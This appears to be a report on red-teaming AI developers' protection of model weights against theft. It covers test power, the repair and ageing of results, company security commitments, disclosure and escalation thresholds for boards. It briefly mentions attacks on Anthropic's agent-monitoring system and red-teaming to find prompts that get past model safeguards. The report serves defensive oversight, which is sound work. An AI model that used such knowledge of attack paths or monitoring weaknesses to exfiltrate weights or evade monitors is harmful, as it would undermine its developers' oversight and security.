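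Cost is unlikely to deter attackers. The institute estimated that a long run on one of its ranges cost about $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, both open-weight models. Neither model could complete The Last Ones, but a gang with $1 million, the budget of an OC3 group in one published threat model, could afford thousands of runs with a model that could complete it.

Evidence from real attacks is more recent and less dramatic. In early November, British officials had not yet seen exploitation rise in line with the surge in newly discovered flaws (Martin, 2026, *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*). Three weeks later, the NCSC reported "a marked rise" since September in AI-assisted attacks. Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*, explains that attackers were combining software designed for red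 teams with cheap open models. They were exploiting familiar weaknesses and had gained no new capability from the tools, which so far have mainly made attacks faster, cheaper and more persistent.

Even that change affects how to interpret an old test. RAND's OC3 category describes criminal gangs and insiders as experts saw them in 2024. A team that imitated such a gang well in early 2026 may not resemble one in 2027, because the gang could by then have tools the testers lacked.

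In the earlier example of 100 developers, 44 got clean results from a test with a power of 0.8. Of these, 14 were vulnerable and 30 were secure, so the chance of theft after a clean result was 32 percent. Now suppose better AI tools let OC3 attackers succeed at 15 of the 30 previously secure developers, although nothing has changed at the developers themselves. Then 29 of the 44 are vulnerable, and the chance of theft is 66 percent. The figure of 15 is invented, but any increase in the number of vulnerable developers would raise the chance of theft after a clean result, which is one argument for giving test results an expiry date.

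Better defences could offset some of the increase. Software makers are also using AI to find flaws, and large suppliers now fix hundreds in a single update, according to the head of the NCSC, whom Martin quotes. Alias Robotics' *The Unfair Advantage in Cyber Defense* claims that an automated defender cut the success rate of AI attackers to between 0 and 55 percent, but the company sells such technology, and the range is too wide to rely on. Martin reported in September that Dave Chismon, an NCSC official, thinks attackers will benefit more for now because defenders can't yet use AI as freely.

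Unlike most organisations that criminals attack, AI developers can test their own networks using their strongest models, with the safeguards off, months before a criminal gang is likely to have anything similar. A developer that does this with its newest model is testing against something like the OC3 attackers of half a year later. If it uses only last year's model, or a human team without AI tools, a clean result may apply to a class of attacker that no longer exists.

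## Repair, retesting and the age of a result

When testers find a route to the weights, the weights are no safer until someone closes it. To interpret a result, a board also needs to know what the developer repaired, whether anyone attacked the repairs, and how much has changed since the test.

### From report to closure

A *finding* is a weakness that testers describe in their report. The developer rates its severity, gives it an owner and a deadline, and repairs it. The testers then *retest* the weakness by attacking it again, and the developer closes the finding if the repair holds. If the developer decides not to repair a weakness, a senior manager should formally accept the risk.

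Financial regulators have detailed rules for planning repairs. For each finding, the European Commission requires a firm to describe the weakness, its root cause, the proposed repair and the expected completion date. The firm must also name who is responsible and explain the risks of doing nothing. The ECB's *TIBER-EU Remediation Plan Guidance* (2025) adds that one manager should be responsible for the whole plan. It also tells firms to fix causes as well as individual faults, so a firm with an unpatched server should patch it and then improve the process that left it unpatched.

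The rules are much looser about the repairs themselves. The European Commission sets a deadline for the repair plan but not for the repairs, and doesn't require a retest. Even the plan can arrive 18 weeks after the attack ends, plus the time the regulator takes to assess the reports. In the UK, regulators review how firms carry out their plans, and the Bank of England advises firms to check that repairs work and reduce their exposure.

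The ECB also allows a firm to leave a finding unrepaired if the risk is within the firm's appetite or a repair would cost far more than it is worth, but the firm has to justify the decision. An AI developer could reasonably accept a weakness in a website with no connection to the weights. If it accepts one on a route to the weights, it should keep counting the finding as open, because an intruder could still use the weakness.

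Four measures cover most of this process:

| Measure | Calculation | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Closed on time | Findings closed by their deadline ÷ findings due | Managers can extend deadlines or lower severity ratings |
| Passed retest | Repairs that held ÷ repairs retested | The developer may retest only the easy ones |
| Recurred | Closed findings that later testers found again ÷ closed findings they checked | Later testers may check very few |
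| Oldest open finding on a path to the weights | Days since the testers reported it | It covers only the paths that testers know about |

The first two measures are best read together. If a developer closes 90 percent of its findings but only 80 percent of the repairs would pass a retest, it has fixed only 72 percent of the findings. The last measure is the most useful for judging the risk of theft, since a developer can't improve it by closing trivial findings.

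### Proposals for AI developers

*AI Security Priorities* proposes that a standard for elite red-teaming should include rules for repair from the outset, such as fixing urgent weaknesses within two weeks and high-priority ones within four. Enforcement would depend on company policy or regulation.

An intruder with a fast connection could copy a reduced model in 42 minutes, so two weeks is a very long time to leave a route to the weights open. A developer should block the route on the day it learns of it, for example by disabling an account or disconnecting a server. It should use the two weeks for a permanent repair, since even that is a short time to redesign an internal service.

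The standard would also require retests. A good retest does more than repeat the original steps. For example, if testers found a powerful account's password in a shared file and the developer changed it, the testers should also check whether someone has saved the new password in the same file. The original testers are well placed to do this because they know the route they took, but for the next full exercise, the Bank of England strongly encourages firms to hire a different testing company.

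Some weaknesses require a developer to redesign a system rather than patch it, and *AI Security Priorities* calls for criteria for deciding when. It does not specify any, but recurrence is an obvious one. The Bank of England, drawing on 13 CBEST assessments from 2025, warns that quick fixes often leave underlying problems, such as a firm's poor records of its own systems, which then produce new weaknesses. If testers find a forgotten copy of the weights in three exercises in a row, the developer needs to delete the copy and also redesign the system so that nobody can make an unrecorded one.

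The last proposal concerns weaknesses that testers find but don't manage to exploit. In CISA's 2022 exercise, the testers ran out of time before they could try a promising plan for reaching a sensitive system. A cautious developer would treat such a plan as an open path until someone shows that it fails. The Bank of England suggests follow-up tests for attack paths that testers notice but can't try within the agreed scope.

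Irregular, whose staff helped write the paper, would profit from mandatory retests. But the Bank of England, which has no such interest, gives similar advice on checking repairs.

### How much organisations fix, and how fast

The best public data come from penetration tests, which are narrower than red-team exercises. The Cyentia Institute's *State of Pentesting Report 2026* (2026) analyses more than 16,500 tests that the security company Cobalt carried out at nearly 3,000 organisations over five years. The typical organisation fixed 86 percent of its high-risk findings, but the rate for all findings was 52 percent.

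The speed of repair varied even more. The report measures it by *half-life*, the number of days an organisation takes to fix half of all its findings, counting those still open. For high-risk findings, the half-life was 10 days at the best organisations and 249 days at the slowest tenth. If each organisation fixed a constant share of its open findings each day, the best would still have about 14 percent open after four weeks, and the slowest more than 90 percent. The example deadlines in *AI Security Priorities* would therefore be demanding even for good organisations.

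Average repair times look better than half-lives because they leave out findings that are never fixed. Cobalt's *Financial Services Industry Strong at Prevention But Weak at Vulnerability Remediation* reports that financial firms took a median of 61 days to fix the serious findings they did fix, but the half-life of their serious findings was 147 days. Averaging the time red teams take to reach the weights involves the same error if it leaves out exercises in which they never reached them.

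The share of findings fixed also depends on how analysts combine the figures. When they pool the high-risk findings from every organisation, the share fixed is about 50 percent, compared with 86 percent at the typical organisation. Cobalt's *The State of Pentesting Report* (2026) explains that organisations with large backlogs pull the pooled figure down. The same thing could happen within one AI developer. Suppose nine teams have 10 findings each and fix 9 of them, while the team running the research cluster has 100 and fixes 20. The typical team has fixed 90 percent, but the company has fixed 53 percent, and most of the backlog is on machines that hold the weights.

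Cobalt sells penetration tests and benefits if customers worry about repairs, and some customers may fix findings without recording it. But the figures at least show that a board can't assume a developer has dealt with last year's report. The board shouldn't rely on senior managers' impressions either. In the Cyentia Institute's survey for the same study, 57 percent of top executives said their organisation consistently met its repair deadlines, compared with 15 percent of respondents who do the work.

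Evidence about red-team findings is thinner. It includes GAO's case of a weapon programme that had corrected only 1 of 20 known vulnerabilities, and an audit by the Pentagon's inspector general (Department of Defense OIG, 2020). The audit recommended that US Southern Command rank every unrepaired vulnerability from its red-team reports by risk, fix the worst immediately and put the rest on an approved schedule. The inspector general's entry for the audit still lists this recommendation as open, but that may partly reflect missing paperwork, so it doesn't prove that the original vulnerabilities remain.

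### Counting findings and counting paths

Even an accurate closure rate can give the wrong impression of the risk of theft, as two invented developers show.

Testers at developer A report ten findings and three paths to the weights. The first path depends on findings 1, 2 and 3, and the second on findings 4 and 5. The third needs only finding 10, a research server that lets any employee's account read the decrypted weights and send out unlimited data. Findings 6 to 9 are not on any known path. The developer fixes findings 1 to 9 on time but postpones finding 10 because researchers rely on the server, so an intruder with one employee's login can still take the weights.

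Developer B also has ten findings, with four known paths:

- Findings 1, 2 and 7
- Findings 3 and 7
- Findings 4, 5 and 7
- Findings 6 and 7

Finding 7 is a backup account that can read both the encrypted weights and the key. All four paths require this account, so the developer can block them by removing its access to the key.

| | Developer A | Developer B |
|---|---|---|
| Findings closed | 9 of 10 | 1 of 10 |
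| Known paths blocked | 2 of 3 | 4 of 4 |
| Known way to steal the weights | Yes | No |

A board that tracked only closed findings would praise developer A and reprimand developer B. To avoid this, a developer can list the findings that each attack path depends on, then look for the smallest set of repairs that breaks every path. Regulated firms already collect much of this information. The ECB's *TIBER-EU Test Summary Report Guidance* (2025) asks them to list the attack paths the testers used, analyse the root causes of successful attacks and connect both to repair priorities.

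Developer B should retest the repair to finding 7 first and then work through the remaining nine findings. If that repair fails, all four paths reopen at once, and RAND's SL3 standard calls for two independent layers of security. An unknown path might also avoid finding 7 but use some of the others. Tracking paths helps the developer decide where to start, and the closure rate is still useful for checking that it goes on to address the other findings.

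### Why results get old

An exercise tests a developer's systems as they are at the time. Brundage and colleagues warn that an audit conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks because AI systems change so often. The same is true of a result about weight theft. A new data centre adds another place from which weights can be stolen, and each new model adds more copies. New employees receive accounts, and former employees may keep theirs. A software update can restore an old setting and reopen a path that the developer had closed.

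Attackers improve too, particularly now that they have better AI tools, so a result can expire even if the developer changes nothing.

A clean result from three years ago deserves little weight because small monthly risks add up. If there is a 3 percent chance each month that some change opens a new path to the weights, the chance of at least one new path is about 17 percent after six months, 31 percent after a year and 67 percent after three years. The 3 percent figure is invented, and a fast-growing developer might face a higher rate.

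### Fixed intervals, expiry dates and retests after change

With a *fixed interval*, the developer runs an exercise every set number of years. This is easy to enforce, and a company can't avoid a test by claiming that nothing important has changed. The EU's three-year rule for significant banks works this way. According to the ECB's *TIBER-EU SSM Implementation Guide* (2025), the ECB can change the frequency, and a voluntary test doesn't postpone the next compulsory one, so a bank can't reset the schedule by testing at a convenient moment. But three years is far too long for a company that may train several generations of models in that time.

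Once a result passes its *expiry date*, the board has to treat the security of the weights as untested, even if the next exercise is late. Brundage and colleagues go further and want audit findings to state their assumptions and to lapse automatically when one fails. For weights, the assumptions might be that no new site holds a copy, that no additional people can read them, and that limits on outgoing data are still in force.

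A third option is to *retest after every major change*, such as opening a data centre or moving to a new cloud provider. This directs effort to the places where new attack paths are most likely to appear. However, a developer under pressure to release a model may decide that no change counts as major, and many minor changes can together do as much damage as a major one. Attackers can also improve while the developer's systems stay the same, and this policy would not prompt a retest when they do.

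Brundage and colleagues recommend combining periodic reviews, reviews after major changes and continuous automated monitoring. A similar mixture is hard to avoid for weights, because a full exercise on the CBEST model takes most of a year. If every result expired after six months, a developer would have a period without a valid result even if it started the next exercise immediately. It could instead run a full exercise every year or so, test each new site before moving weights there, and use automated attacks in between. The automated tests should not extend the expiry date of the full exercise's result, because they don't cover people or buildings.

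Whatever the schedule, the expiry period should start on the last day of the attack, because the reports and the repair plan can take months to arrive.

### A repaired failure or an old clean result

Suppose testers reached one developer's weights this spring, and the developer then closed the path they used and passed a retest. Another developer has a three-year-old test in which the testers failed to reach the weights. The second record may be weaker evidence of security today, even though it looks better.

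In a hypothetical group of 100 developers, 28 have no attack path to their weights, 40 have one, and 32 have three. Testers have a 50% chance of finding each path and keep looking after finding one. Each developer then closes every path its testers found.

| | Clean result | Repaired failure |
|---|---|---|
| No path originally | 28 | 0 |
| One path originally | 20 | 20 |
| Three paths originally | 4 | 28 |
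| Total | 52 | 48 |
| Still vulnerable after repairs | 24 (46%) | 24 (50%) |

The testers missed the paths of 24 developers with clean results. Among the developers that repaired a failure, 28 had three paths, and 24 of those still have at least one that nobody found. When both results are new, a clean result is therefore slightly better evidence than a repaired failure.

As it ages, a clean result can easily become a worse sign than a recent repaired failure. This happens if later changes open a path to the weights at only three of the 28 developers that were originally secure. If they open one at seven, 60 percent of the developers with old clean results are vulnerable.

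The comparison also depends on how many other paths a failure implies. If the 32 worst-defended developers had two paths each instead of three, 50 percent would be vulnerable after a new clean result and only 36 percent after a repaired failure. A developer whose testers got in through one unusual flaw is therefore in a better position than one whose testers exploited careless password storage, which probably exists elsewhere in the company. Fixing the root cause helps in the second case because it can close paths the testers never found.

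The example assumes that every repair works. Without a retest, the path the testers used may still be open. A retest covers only that path, so the strongest evidence would come from inviting the same testers to attack the whole company again. They have already shown that they can reach weights when a path is open, so if they failed this time, that would be more convincing than a failure by a team that has never succeeded.

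## Company commitments, disclosure and escalation thresholds

AI developers publish a good deal about how they protect their weights but very little about what happened when testers attacked those protections, so outsiders mostly have to judge developers' promises. A developer's board can ask for the test results, and it needs rules for how to respond to them.

### What the leading developers promise

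METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, compares the safety policies of 12 AI companies in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). It found that 11 of the policies, including those of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI, cover the security of model weights. Developers generally commit to stronger security as their models become more dangerous.

| Company | What triggers stronger safeguards |
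|---|---|
| Anthropic | Abilities such as helping to make biological weapons or automating AI research |
| OpenAI | A "High" or "Critical" rating for a dangerous ability |
| Google DeepMind | "Critical Capability Levels", the least a model would need to be able to do to cause severe harm |
| Meta | How much a model would help someone carry out a catastrophic threat |
| xAI | Numerical thresholds for malicious use and loss of control |

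All of the triggers in the table concern what a model can do, so none would require a developer to act if testers copied its weights to an outside machine.

Some policies also specify the kinds of attackers they are meant to stop. Google DeepMind's 2025 framework matches dangerous capabilities to security levels on RAND's scale, while xAI's refers to motivated non-state attackers.

The EU's voluntary 2025 General-Purpose AI Code of Practice is more explicit. Developers who sign it must set a security goal that names the attackers their defences should stop, including insiders and outsiders without state backing. The Code lists independent security reviews and red-teaming among the ways to check those defences. According to METR, it also requires measurable tiers of risk, including at least one that the model has not yet reached. A similar rule would suit test results, because a board should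 decide how to respond to a serious failure before one happens.

### Anthropic's commitments and exclusions

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) separates the company's own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry. For AI that could fully automate or dramatically accelerate the work of top research teams, it recommends security roughly in line with RAND's SL4, but Anthropic does not commit to reaching that level alone. The company argues that if careful developers paused while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace.

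This argument is somewhat persuasive for theft, since a thief who can't steal one company's model may steal a similar one from a competitor. It is much weaker for a company with a clear lead, because no similar model exists elsewhere. The policy partly reflects this, as Anthropic promises that, if it has such a lead, it will delay development as needed until it can make a strong argument that it has contained catastrophic risk.

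In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic describes which attackers its current protections should stop. They include cybercriminals, politically motivated hackers and corporate spies. The company explicitly excludes three groups:

- State programmes that specifically target Anthropic.
- About ten non-state groups that have state-level resources and can develop new attacks.
- Insiders who have, or can request, access to systems that process the weights.

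Anthropic calls these protections ASL-3, which is easy to confuse with RAND's SL3. RAND's level covers insiders as well as criminal gangs, so a company can meet ASL-3 without meeting SL3.

The exclusions remained in the next risk report, according to a security blogger's summary, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). Anthropic said that neither it nor any other frontier developer could yet stop the excluded attackers. It also expected the problem to get harder, partly because it is closing off other ways to get at its models' abilities, such as imitating a model through its answers, which makes stealing the weights relatively more attractive.

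Both risk reports list ten security measures, including limits on outgoing data and a second person's approval for access to weights. In February, the list had only one marked redaction, beside the approval rule. In August, Anthropic redacted caveats on six of the ten measures without identifying which six. The measures may now have more exceptions, or Anthropic may be acknowledging more of them. Readers can't tell which, so they can't judge how well the ten measures work together.

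### "We test" and "here is what we found"

None of the five companies appears to have published the result of an exercise aimed at stealing its weights, though they may well run such exercises privately. A list of security measures or a statement that testing takes place does not show how a test turned out.

Much of what Anthropic publishes about red-teaming concerns misuse. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* mentions red-teaming and bug bounties as ways to find prompts that get past a model's safeguards. Anthropic's *Previous goals* also lists a red-teaming goal about misuse, which the company marked as complete in October 2026.

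Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a company-wide security effort that began in April 2026. Anthropic moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, reduced the number of accounts with standing access to systems that hold weights, and set its computing clusters to block outgoing traffic by default. Each team had to meet strict criteria before returning to its normal work, and most had done so by early summer. These changes are substantial, but the company did not publish the criteria or say whether testers had tried to steal the weights before and after the work.

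Developers do publish findings about related problems. A METR employee spent three weeks attacking the system that monitors Anthropic's internal AI agents and found several new vulnerabilities, some of which Anthropic has since fixed. OpenAI used its strongest models to attack the barriers around its training environment and published the findings in *Securing our frontier model training environment*. Both cases suggest a company can publicly describe a failed defence without giving attackers instructions.

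### The six-week delay

In late November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive announced that the company had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. The passage quoted in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) gives two main reasons for the delay, improving the security of the weights and the quality of the model's alignment. A bad test result might prompt the same kind of decision.

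Anthropic does not cite a test result in the passage, and it says that neither an incident nor credible concern about one caused the decision. A private exercise could still have influenced it. Anthropic says it wanted a higher standard than it had at the time, but the passage does not define the standard, so outsiders will have no way to check in January whether the company has met it. If Anthropic had said that an outside team must fail to copy out a dummy file under stated conditions, an auditor could have confirmed the result.

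The passage calls a six-week delay "very substantial" in a race where leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart. People who produce any indicator that can cause such a delay will face pressure.

### A standard for SL5 and a proposal for audits

Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026), in *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, set out a first draft of requirements for stopping the most capable states. Their task force wants developers to have the option of reaching SL5 by 2028 or 2029. The draft covers only measures that take years to arrange:

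- **An isolated network.** Models are trained and used internally on a network with no connection to the outside.
- **Weight enclaves.** The systems that handle weights sit in smaller protected areas, each inside a single facility, with a physical limit on the rate at which data can leave.
- **Secure buildings.** Developers follow rules that the US government uses for rooms holding secret intelligence.
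- **Vetted staff.** Employees fall into five levels of sensitivity, and two people from the highest level must be present in the most protected areas.

The draft includes some tests for developers to run, such as checking a sample of AI chips before accepting a delivery to confirm that the host computer can't read a chip's protected memory. But it omits the family of controls that includes penetration testing in the US government's standard catalogue. This is probably because the draft focuses on slow projects, since later versions will build on existing government requirements. Until then, a developer could spend years building a weight enclave without an agreed way to show that it works.

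Some of the requirements would be easier to test than others. A control team can try to send data out of an enclave faster than the limit allows and measure what gets through. It can't easily test whether vetting would expose a foreign agent. Thiergart and colleagues themselves ask whether private companies can vet staff well enough without government help.

*Frontier AI Auditing* considers who should check such claims. Brundage and colleagues want audits to cover information security along with misuse, unintended behaviour and wider social harms. They propose four levels for how much confidence an audit can support. The first matches the best current practice in AI. The second is their near-term goal for the leading companies, and it has auditors see more private information and rely less on what the company tells them. The third and fourth are not yet feasible. At the fourth, auditors could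 rule out significant deception by the company.

How much an auditor can conclude from a red-team result depends on their access to the test. An auditor who reads only the developer's summary can confirm little more than that the summary exists. They could support a much stronger conclusion if they had helped set the scope, read the testers' logs and spoken to the testers without the developer present.

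### The case for secrecy

A full red-team report would be useful to a thief because it describes the routes that worked, the alarms that failed and the people whose accounts can read the weights. Even a short summary could help. A thief who learns that defenders took two days to notice the testers knows roughly how long there is to work.

Anthropic redacts parts of its public security plans because, according to its *Frontier Safety Roadmap*, it does not want to tell attackers too much about its current protections. Publishing every test failure could also discourage honest testing, because it gives developers a reason to hire teams that are unlikely to find any.

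All of Anthropic's full-time employees can read the unredacted roadmap, and at least 200 receive the unredacted risk reports. A state that can place or recruit an employee may be able to read them too. Redaction is therefore more useful against criminals than against states, which pose the greatest threat.

Withholding exercise results can protect the weights, but it also protects a company from embarrassment, and outsiders can't easily tell which reason applies. Suppose ten developers run exercises and testers reach the weights at six. Three of the four developers with clean results publish them. The other seven publish nothing, including all six where testers reached the weights. Customers who see only the published results will think the industry is much safer than it is.

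### Disclosure without a map

A developer can publish a summary of a red-team exercise without revealing the route the testers took. The summary could state the class of attacker they imitated, how long the attack lasted, the broad categories of attack they covered, whether they were given access at the start, and the furthest milestone they reached. The developer could wait to publish until the repair has passed a retest, provided it sets a deadline so that an unfinished repair can't delay publication indefinitely. Customers and investors would learn a lot from a statement such as "testers given an employee's login copied out a dummy file, and the developer has since closed the route", while a thief would learn little.

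Readers of a summary have to trust the company that wrote it, so someone independent should see the rest. Brundage and colleagues suggest that boards, executives and sometimes regulators receive full audit reports while the public gets a shorter version. Anthropic's policy similarly gives outside reviewers nearly all of its risk reports, and the reviewers publish their opinion of the company's reasoning, including whether they agree with the redactions.

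Anthropic must arrange such a review only when a report covers models that cross its automated-research threshold and is too heavily redacted for readers to judge its conclusions. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps oversee the company, can also request one. Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *Anthropic Risk Report* that the trust had not done so for the August report.

Anthropic's policy requires reviewers to have experience evaluating dangerous AI abilities, which is different from experience attacking networks. The company can divide a report among several reviewers, and those covering weight security should include someone who has run red-team exercises.

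Evaluators embedded in a company could read the full red-team results without taking a copy away, but they would need access to security records as well as to models. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, reports that Anthropic has begun working with embedded evaluators and proposes legislation that would include embedded evaluators and requirements for testing and auditing.

Regulators have two advantages over auditors. They can demand results that a company would rather not share, and they can compare companies and publish findings without naming anyone, as UK financial regulators do. But a regulator that kept every developer's red-team reports would be an attractive target for spies. Inspectors could instead read the reports at each developer's offices and record only the basic facts.

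Developers have good reason to keep attack routes, unrepaired weaknesses and the names of people with access secret. Once a developer has repaired the route used in its last exercise, it has little reason to withhold the date of the exercise, the class of attacker emulated or the milestone reached.

### A minimum record

A board can see the full results, but it needs them in a form that lets it compare exercises. The table shows a minimum record for each of three hypothetical exercises.

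| | Exercise A | Exercise B | Exercise C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacker imitated | OC3 criminal group | OC3 criminal group | OC3 criminal group with AI tools |
| Team | Three of the developer's staff | Five outside specialists | Six outside specialists |
| Effort | 8 weeks, 120 person-days | 12 weeks, 300 person-days | 16 weeks, 480 person-days |
| Granted access | None | An employee's login | An employee's login and a position on the research network |
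| Exclusions | Bribery, suppliers, deceptive emails, research machines | Bribery, suppliers | Bribery, suppliers |
| Furthest milestone | Wider privileges | Copied out a dummy file on day 9 | Found the weights but could not decrypt them |
| Detection | None | Three hours after the copying finished | In week 15, at the weight storage |
| Repairs | 9 of 10 findings closed, none retested | Route closed and retested | All known routes closed and retested |
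| End of attack | 14 months ago | 2 months ago | 3 months ago |

A and C would produce the same headline, that testers did not reach the weights, but the record shows that the two tests had little else in common. In A, the testers could not send deceptive emails or touch the research machines, and the defenders never noticed them. In C, the testers had a large head start and more time, but the encryption still protected the weights.

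Someone also has to estimate each exercise's test power. Suppose the estimates for digital attacks by an OC3 group are 0.2 for A and 0.8 for C, and that before either test the board put the chance of a successful theft by such a group at 50 percent. A's clean result would have lowered that 50 percent to 44 percent when the result was new, while C's lowers it to 17 percent.

The estimate for C needs separate evidence. If the control team planted ten complete routes in a replica and the testers found eight, the 95 percent confidence interval for their success rate would run from 44 to 97 percent. If the true rate were 44 percent, the board's belief would fall only to 36 percent.

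### When a clean result should count

A board can work out the test power it needs from two numbers: the chance of theft it believed in before the test, *b*, and the highest chance it is willing to accept after a clean result, *t*. On the same simplified assumptions as the earlier Bayesian example, the minimum power is:

1 − *t*(1 − *b*) ÷ *b*(1 − *t*)

| Belief before the test | To get down to 30% | To get down to 20% | To get down to 10% |
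|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 0.82 | 0.89 | 0.95 |
| 50% | 0.57 | 0.75 | 0.89 |
| 30% | No test needed | 0.42 | 0.74 |

A developer with weak defences therefore needs a more powerful test to justify the same confidence. Some of these values may be impossible to reach. In the earlier example, where bribery and suppliers were off limits, even perfect testers had a power of only 0.4 against the attacker's full range of methods, so a clean result can't bring a 70 percent belief anywhere near 20 percent. The board could limit its conclusion to digital attacks, as in exercise C, or look for separate evidence about employees and suppliers.

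Each threat category should have its own colour. A developer might reasonably be green for digital attacks by criminals, amber for insiders and grey (untested) for OC5. A single green rating would hide the insider and OC5 results, which most need attention.

### Illustrative escalation thresholds

An *escalation threshold* is the value of an indicator at which someone must act or inform a more senior body. The values below are illustrative, and a developer would have to adjust them to its own systems.

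| Result | Status | Who must know, and when |
|---|---|---|
| Testers copy out usable data before the defenders notice | Red | The full board, at once |
| Testers read decrypted weights or an equally protected marker file | Red | The chief executive the same day, the board within a week |
| A known route to the weights stays open for more than 14 days | Red | The full board, on day 15 |
| Defenders need longer to contain an attack than a thief needs to copy the weights | Amber | The chief executive, within a week |
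| The developer has repaired and retested a successful route, but nobody has attacked the whole company again | Amber | The board, at its next meeting |
| A clean result has a test power below 0.75 or is more than 12 months old | Grey | The board, at its next meeting |
| A clean result has a power of at least 0.75, is no more than 12 months old, and no known route or slow containment remains | Green | The board, in its regular report |

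If several rows apply, the most serious one sets the status. Exercise A is grey because the test was weak and old. B's result went straight to the board, and its status moved from red to amber after the repair passed its retest. C is green, but only for digital attacks by an OC3 group. A major change, such as moving the weights to a new data centre, should turn C grey until someone has tested the new setup.

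The first threshold applies even if the testers began with an employee's login, because every later defence has failed. The board may want to move the weights or postpone a new model before anyone establishes how easily a thief could obtain such a login. A same-day warning should state what the testers reached, whether the route is still open and what the board has to decide, and leave the technical details for later.

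The power threshold of 0.75 comes from the middle row of the previous table, which applies to a board that initially puts the risk at 50 percent and will accept 20 percent. The 12-month limit balances the need for recent results against the time a full exercise takes.

Thresholds are of little use if managers can change them after seeing a result. Mowshowitz expects AI developers to do this when a model crosses a safety threshold in a way that seems harmless, and argues that relaxing a rule should be hardest when a decision depends on it. Anthropic issued five versions of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* between February and July 2026. Frequent revision can be reasonable in such a fast-moving field, and the company publishes each version with a list of changes. For test results, a simple safeguard is to apply any new threshold only to exercises that have not yet begun. The drawback is that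 a board will sometimes have to keep a badly chosen threshold for a year.

### Goodhart's law

Goodhart's law, named after the British economist Charles Goodhart, says that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. If a red indicator can delay a model by six weeks, managers have a strong reason to keep it green, and they can do that without improving security.

Suppose that 50 of 100 developers are vulnerable to theft. If all 100 hire teams with a test power of 0.8, meaning an 80 percent chance of reaching the weights at a vulnerable developer, the teams reach the weights at 40 developers and the other 60 get clean results. If they all switch to cheaper teams with a power of 0.2 the next year, 90 get clean results. An industry report that counted clean results would show a 50 percent improvement, although nobody's defences had changed.

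| How to turn green without better security | Countermeasure | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow the scope | Someone outside the security team sets it, using a list of every place that holds weights | Another person knows where all the weights are, and tests may disrupt more work |
| Hire a weak team | An independent body picks the team, and planted routes measure its skill | Planting realistic routes takes expert time, and a real intruder might find them |
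| Delay the test | A green result lapses automatically | An exercise may fall in the middle of an important training run |
| Prepare for a familiar test | Change the scenario, team and starting point | Results are harder to compare from year to year |
| Make the planted routes too easy | A rival testing company designs them | More outsiders see sensitive systems |

Brundage and colleagues recommend several similar protections for audits. Auditors should define their own criteria and be free to change the scope when they discover a problem. Standard contract terms should stop companies from shopping for a favourable auditor, and people should have to wait before moving between audit and industry jobs. They also want a body that supervises auditors and can withdraw their accreditation. These protections would make audits slower and more expensive, and there are still few qualified auditors.

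In its work on misuse, Anthropic aimed to make its internal red team better at finding ways around its safeguards than all the participants in its bug bounty programmes combined. A developer could similarly check the quality of its own testers by comparing them with an outside team attacking the same replica of its weight storage. Someone other than the developer would have to score the comparison, or the developer could tailor it to produce a good result.

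Indicators can also go wrong without anyone gaming them. From May 2025 to April 2026, Anthropic did not apply its software for blocking dangerous biological requests to traffic from the vendors who supply human feedback. The setting that turned off the blocking also turned off the record of what the software would have flagged, so a manager checking that record would have seen no warnings for 11 months. For weight theft, a control team should regularly trigger a known alarm, such as by making a small transfer from a marker file's location, and confirm that it appears in the figures the board receives. This takes little time, although defenders who learn the schedule may start to ignore the alarm.

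If the security chief's bonus depends on a green indicator, the chief has an incentive to get around each countermeasure. The board could instead reward prompt reporting, as well as repairs that close routes to the weights and pass a retest.

A board could also commission an occasional exercise that does not count towards the indicator or anyone's pay. The board would choose the testers and, until the attack was over, withhold the scope from all security managers except the few needed to run it safely. If the testers reached the weights while the indicator was green, the board would know that its regular tests no longer measured how well the weights resist theft. Such an exercise could cost as much as a regular one, so few developers would run it often.
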